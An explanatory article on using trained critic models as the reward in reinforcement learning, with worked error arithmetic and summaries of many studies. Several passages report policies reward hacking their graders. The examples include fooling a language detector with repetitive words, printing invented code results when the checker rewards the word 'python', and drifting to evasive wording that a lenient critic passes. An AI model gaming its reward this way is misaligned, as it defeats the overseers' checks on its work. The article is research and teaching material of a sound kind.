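# Trained critic models as the reward in reinforcement learning, and how to check their judgements

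## What a critic model is and how it comes to supply the reward

A critic model is a language model that reads another model's output and returns a verdict on it, a written critique of its faults, or both. Developers use critics in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model makes many attempts at a task, receives a score for each, called the reward, and shifts towards whatever scored well. For some tasks a short program can compute the reward. For many others someone or something has to read and judge the output, and a critic can do this faster and more cheaply than human readers. Researchers also call critics judges, graders, verifiers or generative reward models, and usage varies between groups.

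### The training loop

The model being trained is called the policy. Each round of training starts with new prompts, such as a request to summarise an article. The policy generates several outputs for each prompt, which differ because a language model picks each next token (a word or part of a word) at random from a range of likely ones. A program, a person or another model gives each output a reward. An algorithm then adjusts the policy's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make outputs like the high-reward ones more likely and outputs like the others less likely.

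Most versions of this loop also keep the policy close to where it started. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Superalignment of Superhuman Intelligence with Large Language Models*, give the standard objective, which in simplified notation is to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(policy ‖ starting model)

Here x is the prompt, y is the output, r is the reward, and E is the average over prompts and outputs. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the model before reinforcement learning, and β sets how heavily the second term penalises that movement. Only the first term relates to quality, and its reward is a single number for the whole output, which doesn't show which sentence was responsible. If r is too high for some kind of bad output, the algorithm will push the policy towards that kind just as it does towards good outputs.

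### What can stand in for a rule

Rules work well where a task has a checkable result. A program can compare the final answer to a maths problem with the known one, and unit tests can check whether code returns the right values on chosen inputs. Sometimes a program can also check a critique. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models to add six-digit numbers and to criticise wrong sums by naming a wrong digit and its correct value. Hand-written code could check every such critique.

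An essay has no answer key. The quality of advice depends on the circumstances of the person who asked, and may not show for months. A proof in ordinary prose can arrive at a true statement through an invalid step, so comparing its last line with the expected conclusion proves nothing. (Proofs in a formal language such as Lean are an exception, since software can check each step, but most mathematical writing is not in Lean.)

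For example, a prompt might ask for a summary of at most 50 words of an article about a bridge, and the policy might write 62 words and give the wrong year for the bridge's opening. A rule can count the words, but no simple rule can catch the wrong year, because that requires finding the right sentence in the article and recognising that it describes the same event.

Human raters are the oldest substitute for a rule. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) relies on people usually being able to judge an answer faster than they can write a good one. But judging is still slow, and people miss things. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors with a median of five years' Python experience to review code written by ChatGPT. The median review took about fifty minutes, and the contractors still caught fewer of the deliberately inserted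 bugs than language models did. The researchers' critic also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that human raters had marked "flawless", most of them in tasks that didn't involve code.

Reinforcement learning needs a reward for every output the policy samples, far more than people can read. So in RLHF, raters compare a limited number of outputs, and developers train a second model to predict their preferences. This scalar reward model takes in a prompt and an output and returns one number. It is fast enough to score millions of outputs, but nobody can tell from the number why an output got it. A low score for the bridge summary might reflect the length, the date, or a dull opening sentence that raters tended to dislike. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) puts this problem first among the reasons for moving beyond scalar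 reward models.

A critic writes an assessment before it gives a verdict. Given the article and the summary, it might write that the summary exceeds the 50-word limit and then return "fail", which developers can convert into a reward of 0, against 1 for a pass. They can also give the critic a rubric, a written list of criteria, and add up its scores on each. In Shan and Shao's formula the reward is w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w_K s_K, where each s is the critic's score on a criterion and each w is that criterion's weight. Suppose accurate dates carry a weight of 0.7 and length 0.3. A critic that judges both correctly gives the bridge summary 0 on each, for a reward of 0. A critic that misses the false date gives it 1 for dates, for a reward of 0.7, and a developer who reads the scores can see which judgement was wrong. A scalar reward model doesn't allow this kind of inspection. The standard is also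 easier to change with a critic, because a developer can rewrite the rubric without collecting new ratings.

A critic can require more computation than a scalar model, since it may generate hundreds of tokens where a scalar model needs one pass over the text. Written reasons also carry a risk that scalar scores don't, because they can be fluent but false. The critics trained by McAleese and colleagues sometimes reported bugs that did not exist. Their longer critiques tended to cover more of the real problems but were also more likely to contain invented ones.

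### What kind of critic, and what it sees

The word "critic" was used in reinforcement learning long before language models. In actor-critic algorithms, the actor is the policy and the critic is a value function, which estimates how much reward the policy will go on to receive from a given point, such as halfway through an output. The algorithm uses this estimate as a baseline, so an output counts as good when it does better than expected. PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), the algorithm behind much of RLHF, normally trains a value function. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) uses no value function and compares each output with the average of several outputs for the same prompt. A critic model produces the reward that a value function tries to predict, and a PPO run can contain both.

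Some critic models are given a reference answer, a known correct answer to compare with the output. If the reference is 3/4 and the policy has written "the probability is 0.75", the critic only has to recognise that the two are equal. Without a reference, it must find the faults itself, which can take nearly as much competence as doing the task. Similar help benefits people too. McAleese and colleagues found that raters agreed more often about which critique was better when they could see a description of a known bug. A reference would help less with the bridge summary. The critic can check the date against the article, but there are many good 50-word summaries of the article, and differing from the reference summary is not in itself a fault.

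Critics also differ in how many outputs they judge at once. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) defines a judge as a function that takes one or more samples and an evaluation context, such as instructions and criteria, and returns an assessment. Point-wise evaluation takes one sample and gives an absolute score or label, pair-wise evaluation takes two and gives a preference, and list-wise evaluation takes more than two and gives a ranking.

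Point-wise verdicts fit the training loop most directly, because each output gets its own reward. But the critic has to apply the same standard to every output, and people, at least, are bad at this. McAleese and colleagues had contractors rate four critiques of the same problem side by side because human ratings are more consistent within a comparison than across separate ones. They then turned the preferences into Elo scores, a system used to rank chess players, in which a model 100 points ahead of another should win about 64 per cent of comparisons. However, a pair-wise critic picks a winner even when both outputs are bad. If two summaries of the bridge article both contain the false date, the critic will still prefer one of them, perhaps the shorter, and the policy may receive a reward for an output that should have failed.

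### From assisting raters to setting the reward

The first of these critics were built to help human evaluators. Saunders and colleagues, at OpenAI, collected critiques that human labelers had written of short summaries and fine-tuned models to produce similar ones. In one of their examples, a summary places a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique points out that the setting is a video game. Labelers found about 50 per cent more flaws with model-written critiques than they did alone. Later in 2022, Anthropic's Constitutional AI used model judgements to produce the reward. A language model assessed outputs against a list of written principles, and Anthropic used its preferences to train a scalar preference model. That model supplied the reward during training, so the critic influenced the reward only indirectly. Huang and colleagues describe this as the shift from human feedback to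 AI feedback. OpenAI's CriticGPT, the 2024 system of McAleese and colleagues, was again designed to help human evaluators. Contractors inserted bugs into ChatGPT's code, described them, and rated critiques of the altered code. Those ratings trained a reward model for the critic, which was itself the policy being trained. On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63 per cent of the time. Contractors working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer imaginary ones.

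By 2026 at least one large developer, the Chinese company DeepSeek, had let the critic set the reward directly, according to its technical report *DeepSeek V4* (2026). For tasks that are easy to verify, DeepSeek uses rules and test cases. For the rest, it has replaced scalar reward models with what it calls a generative reward model, which uses rubrics to evaluate outputs. The policy itself acts as the grader, rather than a separate model, and reinforcement learning improves both its judging and its answering. DeepSeek says this takes only a small set of human annotations.

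These rewards affect the final model indirectly. DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to train specialist models for separate domains, then trained a single final model to match the output probabilities of more than ten of these specialists on text the final model had generated. A habit that a specialist learned because the grader rewarded it could pass to the final model, even though no grader scored the final model at that stage.

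Academic groups have built many variants. Shan and Shao's table of methods includes DR Tulu, a research agent trained with GRPO against rubrics that change during training, and several systems that apply rubrics to images or audio.

When one network both answers and grades, the grader should be able to detect any mistake the answering model "knows about", which is partly why Saunders and colleagues trained their models jointly on answering and criticising. But if the network has learned a fact wrongly, it will probably also get that fact wrong when grading. The grader can check the date in the bridge summary against the article, but a request for medical advice often comes with no article to check. DeepSeek calls the resulting scores "highly robust" but gives no error rate, so although its report is good evidence that the company relies on a model grader, it offers very little evidence of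 how often that grader is wrong.

### Is the verdict right, and are the reasons credible?

A critic that returns pass or fail can make two kinds of error. The false-positive rate is the share of bad outputs that it passes, and the false-negative rate is the share of good outputs that it fails. A single accuracy figure doesn't separate these errors or show how much their effect depends on the policy. For example, suppose a critic has a false-positive rate of 10 per cent and a false-negative rate of 20 per cent. Early in training, when 90 of every 100 outputs are bad, it passes 9 bad outputs and 8 good ones, so more than half of the outputs it rewards are bad. Once the policy has improved and only 40 in 100 are bad, the same critic passes 4 bad outputs and 48 good ones. This calculation assumes that the error rates stay constant, but the false-positive rate can rise during training if the policy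 drifts towards the bad outputs that the critic passes. Exploiting errors in the reward without doing the task better is called reward hacking.

The critic was right to fail the bridge summary. Whether its reasons are credible is a separate question, which depends on whether the critique is sound and whether it is faithful. A critique is sound if the faults it names exist and justify the verdict, and faithful if the reasons it states are the ones that led to the verdict. The complaint about length is sound, since the summary is 12 words over the prompt's limit. It is also incomplete, a different failing that McAleese and colleagues had their contractors rate separately.

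A critique can be sound or faithful without being both. Suppose the critic would have failed the summary at 48 words too, because of the date, and mentioned the length only because length is easy to put into words. Its critique is then sound but not faithful. A different critic that miscounts a 49-word summary as 53 words, and fails it for that reason, gives a faithful critique that is unsound. Writing the critique first doesn't guarantee that it is faithful. The critic can draw on the critique when it produces the verdict, but the verdict may still depend on something else.

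Early evidence suggested that judging an answer and explaining its flaws are separate abilities. Saunders and colleagues compared how well their models could tell flawed answers from good ones with how well they could state the flaws. They found no clear trend of the gap closing as models grew, and concluded that even large models may have relevant knowledge that does not appear in their critiques.

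What the policy learns depends on which kind of critic it has. If length alone determined the verdict, the policy can earn the reward by cutting 12 words and keeping the false date. If the date also counted against the summary, the shortened version will fail again, and training will continue to discourage the error. The critique has the same wording in both cases, so a closer reading won't show which kind of critic wrote it.

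## How a critic is trained to give correct verdicts

Almost any language model can act as a critic when prompted, but an untrained critic may be useless as a source of reward. In *SWE-CRITIX*, Hu and Chong (2026) asked a 30-billion-parameter reasoning model whether coding agents had resolved software issues. The model correctly rejected 51 of 14,704 failed attempts, and nearly every readable verdict was a pass.

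Developers usually train a critic in four steps. First, they collect good and bad outputs of the kind the critic will judge. Second, they obtain a label for each output that records whether it is good. Third, they fine-tune the critic to reproduce critiques and verdicts prepared in advance. Finally, they apply reinforcement learning, in which the critic writes its own judgements and is rewarded when its verdict agrees with the label.

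### Where the labels come from

Experts give the most direct labels, but they disagree. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), a study by the AI evaluation organisation METR, four maintainers of open-source projects reviewed code changes without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. They accepted only 68 per cent of the 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged.

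A developer can avoid some of this disagreement by inserting the fault, as McAleese and colleagues did. They also asked contractors to check that the current critic missed each new bug in at least one of three attempts, and they updated that critic twice while collecting data. The bugs became noticeably subtler as a result.

Running tests is far cheaper per label, but tests can give wrong verdicts. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used set of coding tasks, and estimates that about 30 per cent of the tasks are broken. Some tests fail correct code because they require details that the prompt never mentioned, and others pass incomplete code because they check too little. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of 138 problems from an older set, though OpenAI chose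 problems that its o3 model could not reliably solve, which are probably the most likely to be flawed. The maintainers in METR's study would have rejected roughly half of the agent-written changes that passed the older set's tests, even after METR adjusted for the maintainers' own inconsistency. Sometimes they objected only to the code's style, but sometimes the code didn't fix the problem.

A stronger model can label anything, including essays and advice. But the critic will learn the stronger model's mistakes along with its good judgement, and a developer whose own model is already the strongest has no stronger model to provide the labels.

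Real-world outcomes come closest to what users want, but they are scarce and hard to attribute. *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses about 152,000 segments of real sessions with OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. Each segment runs from a user's request until the agent declares the work finished. One possible label is whether the project merged the resulting pull request, a proposed change to its code. But a user may repair the agent's code before the merge, and every segment that contributed to the pull request gets the same label, even if someone later overwrote its work. The researchers' alternative was code survival, the share of a segment's lines that remain in the final merged version. Only 6 per cent of segments had a merge label and 4 per cent a survival label. To make use of the rest, the researchers had OpenAI's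 o3 mark every segment for 24 features, such as insufficient testing or a frustrated reply from the user, and trained the critic to predict these as well.

### From labels to example judgements

Fine-tuning a critic requires critiques as well as labels, but a test result provides only the label. A common solution is to have a model write several critiques of each output and discard those whose verdicts disagree with the label.

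Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models*, trained a critic without a stronger teacher. Their system, Critic-RM, starts from pairs of responses in which one is labelled as preferred, usually by a human. Llama 3.1 70B wrote ten critiques of each response, each with a score from 1 to 10, and the researchers kept a pair only if the preferred response had the higher average score. The same model then either ranked the remaining critiques, so that the researchers could keep the best two, or summarised them. Finally, they trained the model to write such critiques, gradually shifting the training towards predicting a numerical reward from the response and critique together.

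On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model prefers the better of two responses, Critic-RM scored 89.6 per cent with summaries and 90.5 per cent with ranking. A standard scalar model trained on the same preferences scored 86.4 per cent. Critic-RM's accuracy dropped without the filter, especially on the harder chat comparisons. However, the filter only compares scores with labels, so a critique that reaches the right verdict for a bad reason can pass. The ranking step might catch such a critique, but in that step the model is judging critiques it wrote itself.

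### Rewarding agreement

The reward in the final step is usually very simple:

r = +1 if the verdict matches the label, and −1 if it does not

If a critic gets +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one, and its accuracy is a, its average reward is a − (1 − a) = 2a − 1. Maximising this reward therefore means maximising accuracy on the training set, so the mix of labels matters. When 80 per cent of outputs are good, a critic that passes every output without reading it averages 0.6. When half are good, it averages 0.

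The reward formula does not depend on the critique. Suppose the label for the bridge summary is "fail". A critic that fails it because of the false date earns +1, and so does a critic that fails it for a spelling mistake it has invented. Reinforcement learning makes both critiques more likely. (Some developers add a reward for sound reasoning. *R-Align*, by Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026, withholds the reward unless a second model also approves the critic's reasoning.) The formula also penalises wrong passes and wrong fails equally, and when the label is mistaken, it penalises the correct verdict.

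### Two critics from 2026

Hu and Chong's SWE-Critix judges trajectories, the step-by-step records of a coding agent's work. Its training data came from a public collection of 258,000 trajectories with test results. For fine-tuning, Hu and Chong gave GPT-5.5 a successful and a failed attempt at the same issue and had it explain what each agent did and why it succeeded or failed. They then adapted these comparisons into judgements of single attempts, because the finished critic is given only one at a time. The 10,390 resulting examples made up 8.7 per cent of the training data. The rest had test results but no critiques. Hu and Chong balanced the passes and failures in this remainder, then used it for reinforcement learning with the agreement reward.

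The critic was tested on issues it had not seen in training. In the table, precision is the share of the critic's verdicts of one kind that the tests confirm, and recall is the share of attempts deserving that verdict that the critic identifies.

| Critic and test set | Attempts | Accuracy | Precision, passes | Recall, passes | Precision, fails | Recall, fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, all | 43,445 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.00 |
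| After fine-tuning, all | 43,445 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| After reinforcement learning, all | 43,445 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| After reinforcement learning, R2E-Gym only | 5,846 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.52 |

About 66 per cent of the attempts passed their tests, so a critic that approved everything would match the fine-tuned model's accuracy while detecting no failures. The final critic is clearly better than that overall, but it approves 36 per cent of failed attempts. On R2E-Gym, one of the three task collections in the test set, it approves 48 per cent of them, and its accuracy is 0.62, below the 0.68 it would get by approving everything. Hu and Chong suggest this may be because R2E-Gym makes up a smaller share of the data. They have not yet used SWE-Critix as a reward for a policy or checked whether its explanations are logical and grounded in evidence.

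Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verify Less, Evolve More*, trained critics to predict whether a proposed change to a machine-learning program would improve its results. They got each label by making the change and running the program. A good critic would avoid many of these runs, which can be expensive. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote eight critiques of each proposal without access to the result, and the researchers kept one that predicted it correctly. If all eight were wrong, they ruled out the most common wrong answer and asked for eight more. If those were also wrong, they gave Gemini the result and asked for reasoning that fitted it. Just under a quarter of the examples needed this last step, so Gemini wrote those critiques to justify a result it had been given.

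After fine-tuning, the 9-billion-parameter critic was 62.4 per cent accurate at judging whether a change would help, against 54.3 per cent for Gemini without special training. Reinforcement learning with the agreement reward raised the critic's accuracy to 66.7 per cent, and a 35-billion-parameter critic trained the same way reached 68.5 per cent. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Gemini because the researchers drew about two thirds of the test examples from those on which its first eight predictions were all wrong, although some of those predictions may have been wrong about the size of an improvement, not its direction. An existing critic, DeepSeek-GRM-27B, scored 58.4 per cent, and its other published scores imply that almost all of its correct answers were "improve". A critic that approved every proposal would therefore probably have scored about 58 per cent, only about four points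 below the fine-tuned critic.

Leaving a critic's reasoning unsupervised can eventually damage its verdicts too. Bai and colleagues also tried a critic that reasoned in free form instead of comparing the old and new programs on a fixed list of criteria. After fine-tuning, the two critics predicted about equally well whether a change would help, hurt or make no difference. Reinforcement learning then raised the criteria-based critic's score from 55.6 to 60.7 per cent and lowered the free-form critic's from 54.6 to 40.3 per cent. The free-form critic's analyses became shorter and relied on superficial shortcuts.

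### When the outputs change

A critic's verdicts may not carry over to outputs unlike those it was trained on. Wang and colleagues trained a critic only on benchmark tasks, with labels from unit tests, and then applied it to real OpenHands sessions. They measured AUC, the probability that the critic scores a randomly chosen good output above a randomly chosen bad one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The critic's AUC was 0.48 for predicting merges and 0.45 for predicting code survival, while the best critic trained with production data reached 0.69 on survival. OpenHands' *Learning to Verify AI-Generated Code* (2026) gives this gap as the reason for training on real sessions.

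However, the benchmark critic was trained on only about 4,200 trajectories, while the others were trained on some 150,000 production segments. It did badly on benchmark tasks too. The attempt it chose out of eight succeeded 45.6 per cent of the time, compared with 57.9 per cent for a random choice. Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) found in *SWE-RM* that critics trained on fewer than 5,000 trajectories could get worse at this kind of selection as the number of candidates grew. Some of the benchmark critic's failure may therefore come from too little data rather than the wrong kind.

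Reinforcement learning also shifts the outputs towards whatever the critic passes. Suppose 2 per cent of the summaries in a critic's test set avoid giving the bridge's opening year by writing "some time ago", and the critic wrongly passes all of them. These errors lower its accuracy by two percentage points. If the policy learns to do this in half its summaries, then even though the critic hasn't changed, it will give the wrong verdict on half of them.

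*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) gives a real case with a simpler learned reward, based on eight features of the text. While the researchers kept that reward fixed, the policy's average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens. To remedy this, they regularly refitted the reward on the policy's recent answers. In *No More Stale Feedback*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied a critic that writes advice for the policy and is rewarded when the revised attempt improves. They found that the policy's typical mistakes changed during training. Freezing the critic lowered final scores by an average of about 8 points for a smaller policy and 6 for a larger one. In a simulated science laboratory, both policies did worse with a frozen critic than with none.

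A critic needs new labels to stay current. *VeriCUA* (2026), a system for agents that operate graphical interfaces, gets them from execution. It first fine-tunes its judge on a teacher's examples whose verdicts match the executed outcome, then continues training it on the live agent's results. But in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026), a reward model that received straightforward updates during training fell towards chance accuracy, and the policy performed worse than one trained with a frozen reward model. Updates helped only with a balancing method. Bai and colleagues describe one way updating can go wrong. As a program improves, fewer changes improve it further, so a critic can stay accurate by rejecting nearly every change, but it then doesn't help find the good ones.

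An easier precaution is to start with varied data. Shum and colleagues separated good trajectories from bad ones best when they mixed the target policy's own attempts with another model's. Bai and colleagues kept their critics frozen but sampled 16 verdicts on each of the policy's ideas, and ran the real experiment whenever four or more disagreed with the majority. Based on their benchmark, about 30 per cent of ideas should have needed a run. In training, 36.3 per cent did, which suggests that the critics were less sure of the policy's ideas than of the test examples. For the same number of real runs, the policies trained this way still received about 110 updates instead of 40 and finished with higher scores.

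### Why held-out accuracy is a weak guide

Developers commonly choose a critic by its accuracy on labelled outputs held out of its training. Lai and colleagues took two critics whose accuracy was within a percentage point of each other on three such benchmarks, and used each to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy. Rewards rose steadily in both runs, but on independent tests one policy kept improving while the other collapsed.

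Shum and colleagues saw the same with two critics for coding agents. The critics raised success rates by 4.7 and 4.5 points when used to pick the best of several attempts, but when used as rewards, one supported steady learning and the other made training collapse. To pick the best attempt, a critic only has to get the top of its ranking right, whereas reinforcement learning uses its scores for all the attempts. The better critic's AUC was 0.095 higher, and it was about three times better calibrated, meaning that its scores were closer to the actual chance of success.

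*RewardBench 2* (2025) concludes that benchmark accuracy is necessary for good training, so a low score still suggests that a reward model will train a policy poorly. It also concludes that accuracy is not sufficient, and *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) cites several earlier studies in which more accurate reward models did not produce better policies.

A more direct check is to measure the critic on what the policy is writing now. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) did this for all 25,600 answers that a small policy produced in each training run, using an answer key hidden from the judge. The average reward never rose above the policy's true accuracy, so in this case the judge's earlier calibration still held as the outputs changed. Where no answer key exists, a developer would have to send samples of the policy's latest outputs to experts throughout training.

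## How a yes-or-no verdict changes the policy

Under GRPO, the effect of a verdict depends on the verdicts for the other outputs in its group. Suppose the policy writes eight summaries of the bridge article and the critic passes one of them. The rewards are then one 1 and seven 0s, and GRPO turns each reward r into an advantage:

A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Let q be the share of the eight outputs that the critic accepts. The mean reward is also q. The 8q accepted outputs each lie 1 − q above the mean and the 8(1 − q) rejected ones each lie q below it, so the squared deviations add up to 8q(1 − q)² + 8(1 − q)q², which simplifies to 8q(1 − q). Dividing by 7, one less than the group size, and taking the square root gives the standard deviation. Dividing 1 − q by that gives:

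advantage of an accepted output = √(7(1 − q) / (8q))

When the critic accepts one of eight summaries, that summary gets an advantage of about 2.47 and each rejected one gets −0.35. When it accepts six of the eight, each accepted summary gets only 0.54 and each rejected one gets −1.62.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, write the basic weight update for such a group as

change in weights = η · (1/8) · Σ Aᵢ ∇ log π(yᵢ | x)

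Here π(yᵢ | x) is the probability that the policy gives output yᵢ to prompt x, ∇ log π is the direction to move the weights to raise that probability, and η sets the size of the step. The weights move in that direction if the advantage is positive and in the opposite direction if it is negative.

When the critic accepts only one output in a group, that output has a strong effect on the policy, because its reward is far above a mean close to zero and no other output has a positive advantage. This makes sense if the verdict is right, since a rare success on a hard prompt is worth learning from. But if the policy cannot yet do the task and all eight outputs are bad, correct verdicts would give eight equal rewards, so every advantage would be zero and the group would have no effect. A critic with a false-positive rate of 5 per cent will pass at least one of the eight in about a third of such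 groups (1 − 0.95⁸ ≈ 0.34). It will usually pass exactly one, and that bad output then gets the full advantage of 2.47.

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a small policy on hard and on easy maths problems, with language models as judges. Early in training, the judges prone to accepting worthless answers passed 19 to 23 per cent of outputs on hard problems, which gives an accepted output an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0. On easy problems they passed 61 to 67 per cent, for an advantage of 0.7 to 0.8. The researchers had fine-tuned the policy to produce worthless answers occasionally. It learned to exploit the judge in 12 of 21 such runs on hard problems and in none on easy ones, although the two sets of problems also differed somewhat in source.

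### The average reward when the critic makes errors

Suppose a share c of the policy's outputs are correct, and the critic has a false-positive rate a and a false-negative rate b. It passes a share 1 − b of the correct outputs and a share a of the others, so the average reward is

c(1 − b) + (1 − c)a = a + (1 − a − b)c

With c = 0.4, a = 0.05 and b = 0.2, correct outputs contribute 0.32 and incorrect ones 0.03, for an average of 0.35.

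GRPO subtracts the group mean, which cancels the constant a. The remaining term is the share of correct outputs multiplied by 1 − a − b, known as Youden's index, which is 0.75 here. If the policy becomes correct 10 percentage points more often, its average reward rises by 7.5 points. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which the critic's errors change slightly. Rad and colleagues show that the average gap in advantage between correct and incorrect outputs is (1 − a − b)/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noisy reward. In this example the gap is 1.57, against 2.04 for a perfect critic, so the signal is about a quarter weaker but still favours correct outputs. The signal disappears when a + b equals 1, as with a critic that tosses a coin, and above 1 training favours incorrect outputs.

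All of this assumes that every incorrect output has the same 5 per cent chance of passing. Now suppose the critic passes 60 per cent of the summaries that avoid giving the bridge's opening year by writing "some time ago". Such a summary earns an average reward of 0.60, while an honest attempt to give the year earns 0.35. Lyu and colleagues point out that a pattern is reinforced when the judge accepts it more often than the average output in its group. The policy will therefore drift towards the evasive wording. Honest attempts would earn a higher average reward only if the policy got more than about 73 per cent of them right. On a prompt where it gets 10 per cent right, they earn 0.125.

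### Do random errors only slow training down?

Rad and colleagues conclude that random errors affect how fast a policy learns but not the eventual outcome, as long as a + b is below 1. Under that condition, the probability of a bad output shrinks towards zero in their mathematical model. They tested this by randomly flipping the verdicts of unit tests while training a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python. As predicted, accuracy rose when a + b was below 1 and fell when it was above 1.

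The noisy runs did not catch up before training ended. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty verdicts, reports that at a + b = 0.7 the model scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 with clean verdicts. More computation may not close such gaps. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested this directly by training two small models on school maths problems with injected errors. (RLVR, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, means training on the verdicts of an automatic checker.) The gap in accuracy persisted even when the models generated many more outputs per prompt.

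One reason may be the penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting point. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) proves that with this penalty, random errors reduce the final accuracy, though it remains above the starting model's. Training settles where the reward and the penalty balance, and random errors weaken the reward signal, so the policy ends up closer to the starting model. Rad and colleagues' prediction of full recovery applies to training without the penalty.

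Policies can still tolerate a lot of random error. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), a coding model's best score was 0.892 with both error rates at 5 per cent. Raising only the false-positive rate to 50 per cent gave 0.878, raising only the false-negative rate to 50 per cent gave 0.896, and raising both gave 0.781. These are peak scores, mostly from single runs, so the small differences mean little. Tolerance also varies by model. Gupta and Joshi cite experiments by Lv and colleagues that flipped the rewards for a share of the training questions. Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0 on a maths benchmark with 40 per cent flipped, against 75.9 with none flipped, while Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30 per cent.

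### Errors that depend on what the policy writes

Most of these studies flip verdicts at random, but a critic's errors usually follow some property of the output. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) call such errors systematic and compare them with random ones. They trained two models to add and subtract decimals, a task where a program can always compute the correct answer, and built specific faults into the checker.

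Systematic false negatives mostly delayed learning. When the checker rejected every answer in English, almost no correct answers passed at first. One of the two models learned to answer in Chinese, and the other learned to insert repetitive words that fooled the language detector. Both then improved at arithmetic.

False positives did more damage. When the checker accepted any answer close enough to the true one, nearly every output was passing by about step 50, and learning stalled because the rewards barely differed. Another version of the checker accepted any output that contained a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the model opened with it and mostly continued to reason correctly, but Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy levelled off at 64.3 per cent, compared with 85.6 per cent with a perfect checker. When the word was "python", the model began to write Python-like code followed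 by an invented result instead of doing the calculation, and its accuracy fell to 0.6 per cent. The effect of each word depended on how the model tended to reason in outputs that contained it.

The checker's error rate before training did not predict these outcomes. Egashira and colleagues also had the checker accept wrong answers on only one side of the true answer, which halved the range it accepted. The checker made fewer errors, but the trained models did worse, probably because the reward pushed them to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

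However, some systematic false positives do little harm. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) ran a preregistered experiment, with the main hypotheses and analyses fixed before the data existed. Two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model trained on the same 250 Python tasks, using GRPO with groups of eight. One copy's reward came from the tasks' original tests, about three per task, and the other's came from about a hundred extra tests per task. A wrong program that passes the original tests will pass them every time, so these errors don't average out as random ones do.

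The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 percentage points. But on new tasks, the model trained on them finished only 0.20 points behind the other model, with a statistical upper bound of 0.75 points on the gap. Zhang checked all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the extra tests and confirmed that 47.57 per cent were wrong. The share of such programs did not grow over 400 training steps, however, and the untrained model was already writing the same wrong programs. Zhang limits the conclusion to small models and short runs.

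The difference may arise because some errors apply to more problems than others. "Certainly" earned a reward on every problem, while a particular buggy program passes on only one task. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) tested this in *Wrong the Same Way*, using a tiny model and 64 multiplication problems. Their checker accepted the right answer and one wrong answer to each problem, so its error rate stayed fixed while they varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer. Before training, about 13 per cent of the model's accepted answers were wrong. After training, the figure was 2.5 per cent when each problem had its own wrong answer and 16 per cent when all 64 shared one. The 16 per cent figure varied widely between runs, and at a higher learning rate the shared wrong answer spread in all ten runs.

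Because the same weights produce the answers to every problem, accepting a wrong answer on one problem makes that answer more likely on all of them, and rejecting it makes it less likely. In an experiment that gave each problem its own weights, the number of problems sharing the error no longer mattered. By this reasoning, a critic that is wrong about one bridge should do much less damage than one that is lenient towards every answer that opens confidently.

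### Rising reward with falling correctness

A policy's reward can rise while its outputs get worse. Suppose the critic's acceptance rate rises from 50 to 60 per cent while the share of accepted outputs that are wrong rises from 30 to 45 per cent. If the critic never rejects a correct output, the share of correct outputs falls from 35 to 33 per cent. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, give the general condition. Let p be the acceptance rate and h the share of accepted outputs that are wrong. Correctness is p(1 − h), and it falls when

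p × (rate of increase of h) > (1 − h) × (rate of increase of p)

Their analysis attributes the growth of h to two effects. First, accepted errors contribute to the update in proportion to their share, so training reinforces them more as they become more common. The second effect depends on how outputs resemble one another. If the change that makes correct outputs more likely than rejected ones also favours accepted errors over correct outputs, training on correct outputs will spread the errors too. This second effect can also shrink the share of errors.

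Moya and colleagues simulated this with contextual bandits, simple problems in which the policy makes one choice in each situation and receives a reward. When 10 per cent of accepted choices were wrong at the start, reward and correctness both improved. At 30 per cent, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50 per cent it fell throughout.

They also prove that no monitor can tell from the training records alone whether the critic is accepting wrong outputs. If every accepted output were correct in one case and some were wrong in another, but the critic gave the same verdicts in both, the prompts, outputs, rewards and weight updates would follow the same pattern. No adjustment based on these records could guarantee fewer accepted errors without also losing correct outputs. The proof doesn't rule out a monitor with outside knowledge, such as an expert or a second model that can judge the outputs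 for itself.
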